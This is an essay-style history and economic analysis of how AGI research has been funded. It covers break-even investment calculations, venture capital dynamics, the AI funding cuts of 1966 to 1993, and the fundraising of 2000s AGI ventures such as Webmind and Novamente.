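The chance of success therefore has to exceed C × (1 + r)^T / W, which is the break-even chance.

An AGI project that costs $50 million and would be worth $10 billion would need only a 0.5% chance of success to justify funding if the payoff were immediate. Venture capital firms commonly require a return of about 30% a year. At that rate, $10 billion in 20 years is worth only about $53 million today, so the project would need a 95% chance of success. If the wait were eight years, it would need about 4%. A charitable foundation that requires only 5% a year could wait 20 years and still need only a 1.3% chance.

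| Discount rate | Break-even chance, 8-year wait | 20-year wait | 40-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 23% |
| 30% | 4% | 95% | Even certainty is not enough |

If the foundation and the venture fund both think the project has a 10% chance of success after 20 years, the foundation should fund it and the venture fund should not. Doubt that success will come soon is enough on its own for a venture fund to turn a project down, but not for a patient donor to do so.

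Other doubts affect other parts of the calculation. Doubt about the current method lowers p for projects that use it and may raise p for projects that use a different one. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible sets p to zero. Doubt about returns lowers W. If competition between laboratories cut the prize from $10 billion to $500 million, the venture fund would need an 82% chance of success even with an eight-year wait. A funder who thinks the term "AGI" doesn't refer to anything can't do the calculation.

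Nobody knows T, and using the average of the possible dates can mislead. Suppose a successful project is equally likely to take 8 years or 32. The average is 20 years, but the venture fund now needs only an 8% chance of success, because nearly all of the project's value today comes from the possibility that it finishes early. A fund manager should therefore care more about how likely a researcher thinks an early date for AGI is than about the researcher's middle estimate.

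Using the full 30% rate may also count the risk of failure twice. Investors often calculate their required return as if the company will succeed, so part of the 30% makes up for other companies that fail, but the rule already allows for failure through p. If half of the 30% is an allowance for failure, the right rate is 15%, and the break-even chance for a 20-year wait drops from 95% to about 8%. That is still six times the chance the foundation needs, but an optimistic fund manager might accept it.

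The rule also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the venture fund gives an eight-year project a 6% chance, which is enough to justify paying today. The expected profit is about $24 million. Next year, a rival laboratory will publish a result that will either raise the chance to 18% or reduce it to zero, and the fund thinks the good result has a one-in-three chance. If the fund waits and pays only after a good result, its expected profit is about $44 million in today's money. So a funder who believes in a project may still have good reason to delay, as long as nobody else takes the opportunity first.

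By-products also matter. If the 20-year project produced translation software worth $30 million today, its net cost would be $20 million, and the venture fund's break-even chance would fall from 95% to 38%.

Finally, W covers only what the funder gains. A project can pass the test while causing large losses for other people, or fail it despite offering them large benefits that the funder can't charge for. A government or a philanthropist may want to count these effects, but a private investor has little financial reason to.

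### The life of a fund

Even a venture capitalist who would accept a low return usually has to pay investors back by a deadline. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (2021) that most venture capital firms invest on behalf of "limited partners", such as pension funds and university endowments, through funds with a ten-year life. The firm invests the money in the first few years. It then has to sell its stakes and pay the limited partners, and successful sales usually come seven to ten years after the investment. A manager who put the money into a project that would pay nothing for 20 years could not meet that deadline.

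But a venture fund can sell its shares before AGI arrives. DeepMind's early investors got their money when Google bought the company four years after its founding. For a venture fund, T is therefore the time until somebody will pay a good price for the company, which depends on what that buyer believes. A fund manager who thinks AGI is 30 years away can sensibly back an AGI laboratory if a large company is likely to want to buy it in six.

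The ten-year life favours research that will interest a buyer within the decade, because it yields a product or brings together a team that is hard to hire. It works against research whose intermediate results, even if important, can be appreciated only by specialists.

The limited partners' own finances also affect how much money is available. Janeway and colleagues point out that they tend to commit more to venture capital after high returns, although those returns come mostly from investments made seven to ten years earlier. Falling share prices can lead them to commit less. For example, a pension fund may want 15% of its assets in venture capital. If its other investments lose 30% of their value while the reported value of its venture holdings, which changes slowly, stays the same, venture capital will make up 20% of the total. The fund may then commit less to new venture funds. An AGI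 company could lose its chance of funding this way even if nobody has changed their mind about AGI.

### Payment in stages

Investors rarely pay for a whole project at once. With staged financing, they pay for enough work to learn something and then decide whether to continue.

Paying in stages can make a doubtful project worth funding. Suppose the $50 million project will take eight years and the venture fund gives it a 2% chance of success. Its expected value today is about $25 million, so the fund should refuse. But suppose the first $5 million pays for a demonstration. One project in five passes, including every project that would eventually succeed, so a project that passes has a 10% chance of success. The fund can pay $5 million, stop if the project fails the demonstration, and pay the other $45 million if it passes. Ignoring the time between payments, the expected profit is about $10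 million.

The calculation works only if the project can produce an informative result early. If the researchers need the whole $50 million before they have anything to show, the fund would refuse again. Staging therefore favours work that can be demonstrated early over theory and over systems whose parts are useful only in combination. It can also favour narrow AI over AGI research, because a program for one task is easier to demonstrate in a year than general ability.

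Cheaper experiments change which companies can pass this kind of test. Janeway and colleagues describe how cloud computing, available from 2006, let start-ups rent computers in small amounts instead of buying them before knowing whether their product would work. Early-stage investment grew as a result. Janeway and colleagues also suggest that this may have left less money for sectors where investors could not test ideas so cheaply. A laboratory that needs a very large computer for its first convincing experiment gets less help from cheap rental than a company making a phone app.

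### How promises become obligations

Researchers usually have to promise results to get their next round of funding. The sociologist Harro van Lente, who co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), described a cycle in which such promises turn into requirements.

When researchers promise a result to attract support, and funders and other researchers accept the promise, they add the work to their agendas and give it money and staff. The researchers who made the promise then have to deliver what they said the technology could do, and they choose their next projects accordingly. Other laboratories feel pressure to work on it too, because ignoring it would put them at a disadvantage if the promise came true.

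Expectations can also protect research from doubt. In a study of a project at the Dutch chemicals company Akzo, van Lente found that expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody has shown that the technology is useful. AGI research was in this position for decades.

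The Expectations Network, a group of scholars that began work in 2002, observes that early hype in new fields often far exceeds what follows. If a funder has written these early promises into a grant, researchers can later miss a target they would not have set for themselves, and the funder may take this as evidence against the whole field. Such obligations favor goals that are easy to state and check over exploratory work, in which researchers do not yet know what they will find.

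Case studies show how this cycle can work, but not how common it is. It is also hard to tell whether a project survived because of its promises or because it was good.

### Doubt as a price

An investor with doubts may still invest but ask for better terms. Suppose a laboratory would be worth $10 billion in eight years if it succeeded, and an investor who requires a 30% annual return is considering investing $50 million. If the investor thinks the chance of success is 20%, a fair share of the company is about 20%. At a 10% chance, the fair share is about 41%, and at 5% it is about 82%. Below about 4%, even owning the whole company would not provide the required return.

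If an investor who doubts that AGI is near asks for too many shares, the founders may lose their reason to carry on. The investor can reduce this problem by asking for control instead, such as board seats or the right to replace the chief executive. But a sceptical investor with control of an AGI laboratory can direct its staff to work on something that will sell sooner. Demanding terms therefore favour founders who will accept this over those who insist on keeping a distant research goal.

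Founders get better terms when investors have plenty of money. Janeway and colleagues cite a study by Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner of more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995, which found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%. Investors competing for a company may also offer its founders more control, such as shares with extra votes. Founders with the same idea and the same chance of success can therefore end up with much more freedom if they raise money in a boom.

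### Imitation

At a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, Marian Gazdik of the entrepreneurs' network Startup Grind said that "investors are like sheep" and "always wait for the first big move". Futurism reported the remarks in *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence*. Investors copy each other partly because of fashion, but they can also have a good reason to do so.

Early investors in a start-up usually can't afford to support it until it makes a profit, so they depend on later investors to take over. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the danger that later investors will not appear "financing risk". Suppose an investor believes that a laboratory has a 10% chance of success if it gets all the money it needs. The laboratory will have to raise money twice more, and each time there is a 50% chance that the market will have lost interest, whatever the laboratory has achieved. Its chance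 of success is then 2.5%, below the 4% that a venture fund needs for an eight-year project, so the investor should refuse because of other people's doubts, even without sharing them.

If everyone expects the others to invest, however, the 10% chance still holds and they should all invest. The same project can therefore attract money one year and none the next, even if the evidence about the technology hasn't changed.

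Investors sometimes abandon companies for reasons that have little to do with those companies. A 2015 study by Richard Townsend, which Janeway and colleagues review, found that after the dot-com bubble, venture capital firms with more money in information technology were more likely to stop funding their companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. Other research in the review found that in downturns venture capitalists favour start-ups that will soon cover their own costs, or save their money for companies they already own.

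Investors who imitate one another favor research in fields that already attract investment and companies that can survive without another round of funding. Both preferences put an unfashionable approach to AGI at a disadvantage, which is one reason doubt about a method can be self-fulfilling.

### Start-ups in hot and cold markets

The best data on how investors' mood affects the kind of company they choose come from outside AI. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They classed each of the 80 quarters in those years as active if investors funded more start-ups than in the median quarter, and as quieter otherwise. They also recorded what had become of each company by the end of 2010.

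| | Active quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public, meaning that they sold shares on a stock exchange.

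Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors fund riskier and more novel companies in hot markets. Start-ups funded in active quarters failed more often, but those that succeeded were worth more. If investors had lost their judgement and funded worse companies, the successes should have been worth less. Multiplying the share that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each start-up funded in an active quarter and $26 million for each one funded in a quieter quarter. This excludes acquired companies, and start-ups in active quarters also used more money, so it does not show that investors earned more.

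The dot-com boom could have produced the whole pattern, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf repeated the analysis without companies first funded from 1998 to 2000. The link between hot markets and failure weakened by more than half but did not disappear, and the link with value barely changed. They also compared each investor's choices at different times and found that the same investors took more risk in hot markets. The larger successes came mainly from experienced investors. Less experienced investors had more failures in hot markets without clearly bigger successes.

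Showing that plentiful money caused the change is harder, because an exciting new technology might both attract money and be risky. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tried to separate the two explanations using data on leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies, often in old industries. Pension funds and endowments tend to set an overall amount for private companies, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds usually do too. Money that buyout funds raised five to eight quarters earlier should have little to do with the quality of new start-up ideas. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the changes in venture activity that this money predicted, the effects were larger than in the simple comparison.

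The method fails if the optimism that brings money into buyout funds also changes what entrepreneurs try two years later. Patents are also an incomplete measure of novelty, especially for software. Still, the results fit the account of financing risk well. AGI start-ups are extremely risky and novel, so they should be among the first to lose funding when the market cools, even if investors' opinion of AGI stays the same.

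### Fear of a rival

So far, doubt has only reduced funding. A funder with something to lose may pay in spite of it.

Suppose a large company requires a 10% annual return and thinks the $50 million project has a 1% chance of producing AGI in 20 years. The $10 billion prize is worth about $15 million today after allowing for the wait and the chance of failure, so the company should refuse. But suppose also that if AGI proves possible, a rival will build it too and destroy $90 billion of the company's existing business unless the company has its own AGI. Success is then worth $100 billion, including the loss it would prevent. This raises the project's expected value today to about $149 million, so the company should fund it even though it thinks the project has a 99% chance of failing.

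Microsoft's internal emails from before its first investment in OpenAI show worry about Google's lead in AI. Governments can have the same worry about other governments, and the losses they fear may be military.

Funders who fear a rival tend to back research that resembles the rival's, because they want whatever the rival might get. They also favour speed and secrecy, and are less willing to delay a project to check whether it is safe. They have little reason to support people with a different method unless a rival takes it up first. Because fear can make sceptics spend heavily, a company's large AI budget may reflect what its competitors are doing more than its own forecast for AGI.

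### The argument that only governments would pay

The Prague panel at which Gazdik spoke discussed investing in general AI, and its six members concluded that private investors would not fund it. According to Futurism, they argued that venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years, and that AGI was much further away than that, if it would ever exist. Start-ups would therefore keep building narrow products, and people who wanted to build AGI "would never get the private funding they needed". Governments, which have no shareholders waiting for a return, would have to pay until AGI became a realistic short-term goal.

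AGI researchers had already debated in 2007 whether venture capital suited their work. As a general prediction, however, the argument already had a counterexample in 2018, because DeepMind had raised venture capital years earlier. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion privately, and in November it completed a public sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), a total of about $93.5 billion. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it was the largest initial public offering ever and the first by a major AI laboratory.

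The panel was right about how long venture funds can wait, but it wrongly assumed that a laboratory would have nothing to sell until it had built AGI. Language models were useful long before most people would call them AGI, and the research that improved them also produced revenue. The panel also assumed that all private money came with a ten-year deadline. A large company can wait longer, and somebody who buys shares on a stock exchange can sell them the next day. Many of Anthropic's new shareholders may care only about its sales, but their money can still pay for research towards AGI.

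Some of the panel's members suggested that governments should give the public money to private managers like themselves, a suggestion that Futurism advised readers to treat with skepticism. A weaker version of their argument is more convincing. Nobody can own a general idea about how to build intelligent machines, so a company that pays to develop such an idea may see its competitors profit from it. Governments have less reason to mind this, and they paid for much of the early research in AI. But they could also lose patience, and they had ways of withdrawing money that did not depend on any market.

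## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1993 and whether doubt caused them

Governments funded most early AI research and cut that funding several times between 1966 and 1993. Companies also made cuts in the late 1980s. The individual decisions behind these AI winters had more varied causes than the loss of faith in thinking machines that popular histories often cite. Of the main cuts, only Britain's in 1973 followed an explicit argument that general intelligence was far off, and the funder had other reasons too.

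### Machine translation, 1966

In the 1950s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA began paying for research on machine translation, mainly so that Americans could read Russian documents. In 1964 they funded the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise them on this research.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two reasons for funding research on automatic language processing. The research could be intellectually challenging and relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise early practical benefits. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the work for practical benefits, and judged it by that standard.

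Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, summarises the evidence that machine translation did badly. An Air Force system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and prepare the output, while outside translators took at least 65 days. Uncorrected output was faster to produce, but the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read it. On that basis, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. There was also no shortage of translators, since about 500 were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington. In terms of the break-even rule, the committee thought success was unlikely and would not be worth much. It did not consider whether a machine could have general intelligence.

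ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks the figure for American machine translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment, work abroad and the committee's own costs.

Hutchins says the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But the funding agencies had started to withdraw before the committee finished. Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their spending for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown University's project received no funding after 1963. The report probably made the cuts deeper and harder to reverse. *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, an article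 published at the time in Communications of the ACM, said the report "disturbed a good many research administrators" in the government and brought so much bad publicity that the future of machine translation was uncertain.

Some work survived, including a University of Texas project that continued until 1975. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory still used raw machine translations because they arrived quickly. Pierce also asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Reviewers had feared that officials would read the report as a reason to stop funding that field too.

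### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's report on the field. Lighthill finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from other scientists.

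In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two through machines that imitated a range of human abilities. Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and brain research but thought the work on robots had failed.

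Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If a program has 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four steps and about 590 trillion of ten. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further ahead. Programmers coped by building in human knowledge of which options were worth trying, but knowledge about chess was no help with chemistry. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning.

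Lighthill directly doubted that general intelligence was near. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he thought that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He reported that most students of the subject did not expect highly general learning systems in the 20th century, and none appeared by then.

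But Lighthill had another reason for disliking this research. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) argues from Lighthill's papers that he believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. A robot that stacked toy blocks did not meet that standard, no matter how soon general intelligence might arrive.

The council may also have wanted a particular conclusion. Agar found that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The steer alone is not enough evidence for that claim. However, there had been serious quarrels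 among the Edinburgh researchers, and in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that the report had helped the university continue its main AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

According to the usual account, the government then ended support for AI at most British universities, though work continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Lighthill had not proposed specific funding levels, and had expected automation and brain research to make substantial progress. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with Alvey, a £350 million computing programme that included AI. The government started it out of fear of a rival Japanese programme, after researchers' own arguments had failed to restore funding.

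The Lighthill report is the best evidence from this period that doubt about general intelligence can make researchers lose funding. But because Lighthill was steered, it is hard to tell how much he changed the council's mind and how much he gave it a public reason to do what it already wanted to do.

### DARPA in the 1970s

The US defence research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, had been AI's most generous funder. In the 1960s it gave large sums to a few laboratories, especially at MIT and Stanford, without holding formal competitions or requiring specific deliverables. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, believed in "funding people, not projects".

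During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to have a military purpose. Haigh gives 1973 as the date of the law that restricted ARPA. The date matters because a 1969 law could not have been a response to the 1973 Lighthill report. Whichever date is right, the requirement covered defence research in general, so AI laboratories could have lost money even if all the officials involved had expected AGI by 1980.

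DARPA's staff also had complaints about AI in particular. The roboticist Hans Moravec later blamed the same escalating promises that Patrick Winston had admitted to. He said some DARPA staff wanted to teach the researchers "a lesson" by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing, though this is his memory of what others said.

The best-known disappointment was a five-year programme on speech recognition that began in 1971. DARPA hoped for a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot, but Carnegie Mellon University's system could recognise speech only if people used words in particular orders. Carnegie Mellon and two other groups demonstrated their systems in 1976, when the programme was due to end, so at least part of it ran its full course, although a common account says that DARPA felt cheated and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. DARPA's complaint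 was about a particular product, but a separate DARPA study suggested that most AI research was unlikely to produce anything useful in the foreseeable future. A funder could doubt that the research would be useful without having any view on when AGI would arrive.

Haigh disputes that the 1970s were an AI winter. SIGART, the main American association for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than the computing society it belonged to. Haigh suggests that the cuts hit the leading laboratories hardest, and that researchers from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches that shaped how AI researchers remember the decade.

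These membership figures show that the cuts did not drive people out of the field, but they measure interest rather than money, so they do not show that total funding was maintained. Some researchers changed subject instead of leaving. When ARPA's money for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, Peter Hart moved to expert systems and later co-founded a company to sell them.

### The collapse after 1987

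Expert systems gave AI its first large commercial market. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote their knowledge as rules, tested the rules on cases, and corrected those that led to mistakes. The most famous system, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into complete computer configurations at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC boasted of saving over $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years, so the savings are uncertain. By 1985, companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI.

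Expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own. Other companies found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones, at wages that the AI boom had pushed up. Many gave up after learning that the systems cost more than they were worth to them. Their doubts about returns came from experience and had little to do with AGI, because each expert system covered only a narrow subject.

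Lisp machines were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could also run Lisp well, so the Lisp machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, lost its market within a year. This could have happened even if customers had not changed their minds about AI.

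The government cut came from DARPA, which had returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its managers promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles, and assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and cancelled new AI spending under the programme in 1988. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed.

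Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose history of the programme Haigh draws on, write that DARPA's leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and redirected computer research towards high-performance numerical computing. DARPA had therefore lost confidence in a set of projects and their methods, but not in computing. The vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a basis for later work on self-driving cars.

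Cyc, an attempt to give a computer enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading, outlived most of the expert-systems industry. This suggests that doubt about general intelligence did not drive the collapse, since such doubt should have hurt the most general projects first. Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, had estimated that writing down the necessary knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. The industrial consortium that paid for Cyc began to fall apart in 1994, and a private company took the project over and continued it.

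### The warning of 1984

Some researchers had expected trouble. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion held in Austin, Texas, the year before. Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among experienced researchers about excessive expectations. In his worst case, DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its computing programme, start-ups would close, and everyone would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

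Two other panelists, Roger Schank and XCON's designer John McDermott, are usually credited with describing how such a winter would develop. Pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would then make severe cuts, and serious research would end.

The cuts rarely followed the sequence of researchers losing faith, bad publicity, and then reduced funding. In machine translation, some researchers lost faith early, including two who later sat on ALPAC, but the agencies reduced their spending before the committee's report brought the bad publicity. In Britain, many researchers admitted their disappointment to Lighthill, but the funder had already commissioned his review, and the best-known public argument, a debate that the BBC broadcast in 1973, came after the review. At DARPA in the 1970s, a law and unmet promises can explain much of the cut, even without bad publicity.

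The collapse of the late 1980s fits the prediction better, since researchers were uneasy three years before it began. But companies and governments still spent more in the meantime. Haigh's count of words in English-language books shows that discussion of AI peaked in the late 1980s and fell sharply in the 1990s, after the failures had begun. This is only rough evidence about public opinion, because books appear slowly and a mention can be favourable or not. Still, high running costs and cheaper rival computers seem to have mattered more than pessimistic journalists.

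Researchers' doubt probably mattered most in the case of the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits on what simple perceptrons could do. Networks with more layers could escape these limits, but nobody yet knew how to train them well, and neural network researchers struggled to find major funding in the 1970s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the proofs did not settle the matter by themselves, and that people came to see them as decisive because supporters of the rival approach, which used explicit symbols and rules, had become the field's established authorities. Minsky was very optimistic about AI, so this was doubt about neural networks as a method, and it helped one group of believers in machine intelligence at the expense of another.

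### What funders remembered

The cuts had different causes but left funders with similar habits, including distrust of the term "artificial intelligence". Companies had already promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial name in the 1980s, and neural network researchers called their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". The distrust was not universal, and in South Korea funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

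The other habit was a preference for work with a stated use. ALPAC, Lighthill and Congress had all asked for one, and DARPA had some success funding such work. DART, a military planning system that grew out of DARPA's AI research, reportedly saved enough money during the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the agency had spent on AI. Applying for funding was much easier for a researcher with a cargo-scheduling program, who could say who would use it and how much it would save, than for someone who wanted to build a machine that could learn any job.

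## How AGI projects looked for money in the 2000s

A few small groups kept trying to build generally intelligent machines after 2000, although most funders wanted work with a stated use. Their money came from relatives, wealthy enthusiasts, donors, and customers who had asked for something simpler. Ben Goertzel, the best known of their leaders, said that a modest sum would allow rapid progress towards AGI, and he later raised more than that. His results are therefore some evidence about whether doubt held back ideas that would have worked.

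### A name that investors disliked

Markoff (2005) reported in the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* that when AI's reputation was at its worst, some people in computing avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence" for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers". In June 2007 The Economist quoted Alex Castro as saying that even the term "voice recognition" put investors off, because they associated it, like AI, with systems that had too often failed. A year earlier the Pittsburgh Business Times had reported that some people thought the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of funding.

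These remarks come from a few people and don't show how many proposals failed because of a word. AI was also becoming respectable again by then, at least for uses such as driving. Markoff was writing about five robot vehicles that had just crossed 132 miles of the Nevada desert in a DARPA race, and some researchers were talking of an "A.I. spring". John McCarthy told Markoff that interest from journalists and investors had "fluctuated wildly", while government agencies, especially DARPA, had kept supporting the field.

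People who wanted to build a machine with general abilities needed their own name for it. Around 2002 Goertzel, a mathematician turned entrepreneur, was looking for a title for a book of essays on the subject, and his former employee Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it had not caught on. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* instead credits Voss, another entrepreneur, and others with coining the term in 2001.

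The new name, "AGI", helped these researchers find one another, and they held a workshop in 2006 and yearly conferences from 2008. It was probably less useful with investors, because it made obvious an ambition that funders distrusted and that the term "machine learning" hid.

### Webmind

Goertzel had first tried to build such a machine during the dot-com boom. In 1998 he and five co-founders got the first money for a company, later called Webmind, that would create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". Their design treated a mind as a huge population of small programs, or agents, that looked for patterns in data and in one another and could create new agents. Some agents reasoned logically, some processed language, and others created new procedures by simulating natural selection. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from their interaction.

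*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) describes how one company raised money. Venture capitalists turned the founders down at first, so the family of one founder, Lisa Pazer, paid for the first few months. A column in the Wall Street Journal then brought in money from wealthy readers, and a friend's loan kept the company running until it closed a deal with a small Chicago venture capital firm. One of the firm's partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. In 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run the foreign exchange group at the Swiss bank UBS, joined as chief executive and invested a substantial amount.

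Few of these people seem to have believed that AGI was near. Goertzel thought only a handful of the early investors understood the project and the rest were backing clever people during a bubble. A partner at the Chicago firm pitched Webmind to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because they would either get rich or have a good story to tell.

At its peak Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil, and Goertzel later said its AGI research team had 45 people. The company tried to fund this research by selling narrower products. The first was a program that read the news to predict financial markets. It did well in tests, but potential customers had met too many frauds and self-deceived inventors to believe the results. Webmind then built software that sorted documents into categories and found a few customers for it, including the American office of a large Swiss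 bank.

The crash of 2000 led internet companies to stop buying software and an overseas media company to abandon a planned investment in Webmind after eight months of negotiation. Part of a replacement deal collapsed when one of the investors became involved in a minor scandal, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel thought the thinking machine was three-quarters finished, and according to a notice from Webmind Inc., it was due for completion in mid-2002. But the first version to combine all the modules hadn't run until the start of 2001. It had more than 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it was hundreds of times too slow for the team to start teaching it. The engineers had ideas for speeding it up, but nobody had seen the complete system learn much. Webmind closed because its investors ran out of money or nerve, so its closure isn't evidence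 that the design was either wrong or nearly right.

In hindsight, Goertzel wished he had been guaranteed five years of funding, which makers of new computer chips can sometimes get. But chip investors know roughly what the finished product will do and who will buy it.

### Customers who wanted something else

A few dozen Brazilians and a handful of Americans kept working on the engine without pay. In June 2001, about a dozen former staff sought a first investment in a company that would analyse data on genes and proteins. Their business plan, *Cognitive Bioscience* (2001), promised that the company would dominate that market using "artificial cognition technology".

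Goertzel's next AGI company, Novamente, supported itself with contracts for applied software. In 2008 it released some of its code as an open-source project called OpenCog, which attracted small amounts of support from several places. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China used it to control robots, and by 2010 Goertzel expected to have enough money to employ a handful of full-time staff for two years.

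The contracts kept the team together but determined much of what it built. Goertzel estimated in 2010 that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of the design, mostly the parts that Novamente's customers could use. The other parts mattered more for AGI, and he did not expect a partly built system to have a proportional share of the complete system's abilities.

Peter Voss had money of his own from a software company that he had listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold. He then spent ten years studying intelligence before starting Adaptive AI in California in 2001. The company finished its first general-purpose engine in 2008, and Voss launched another business, Smart Action, to sell automated telephone services based on it. Customers wanted the service to answer their callers' questions, and as a result "our AGI research was essentially halted", Voss told Futurism in *AGI Innovations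 secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*.

Voss's six years of commercial success had paid for little progress towards AGI. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, he explained that writing human knowledge directly into a system always gives good results sooner and more cheaply than getting the system to learn it, so each sale pushes a company away from generality. In 2014 he started a separate company, AGI Innovations, to resume the research, and it raised $4 million.

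### Founders' fortunes and donations

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, was rich and respected enough to avoid most of these difficulties. The Strauss-Hawkins Trust had already paid for a neuroscience institute. Its assets went to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005 and became the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. That March, Hawkins and his long-time business partner Donna Dubinsky announced Numenta, a company formed to develop a type of computer memory modelled on the mammalian cortex (the brain's outer layer), according to Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005).

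Newspapers across the United States covered the announcement. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a sceptical essay on the search for human-level AI, Kassan (2006) attributed the coverage to Hawkins's reputation as an inventor. The same idea would have sounded foolish from a stranger. Numenta was still raising money six years later, when Xconomy's *Numenta Secures $5,000,000 New Round* (2011) reported an investment from an undisclosed source.

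The Singularity Institute, a charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, relied on donations. It originally planned to build an AI itself, but Yudkowsky soon came to think that a machine smarter than people would be extremely dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals. The investor Peter Thiel became the institute's most important donor, and in 2006 he offered to match up to $100,000 of other donations.

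Yudkowsky later complained that meeting donors' objections did not bring in their money. Some said they would not support an organisation that wrote no software, so the institute backed OpenCog. Others objected that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it made Goertzel, a former professor, its director of research. He said that support from famous people such as Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did help. This is one frustrated fundraiser's account, but it suggests that the stated objections were often not the real ones, or that donors who could not judge the research relied on who supported it.

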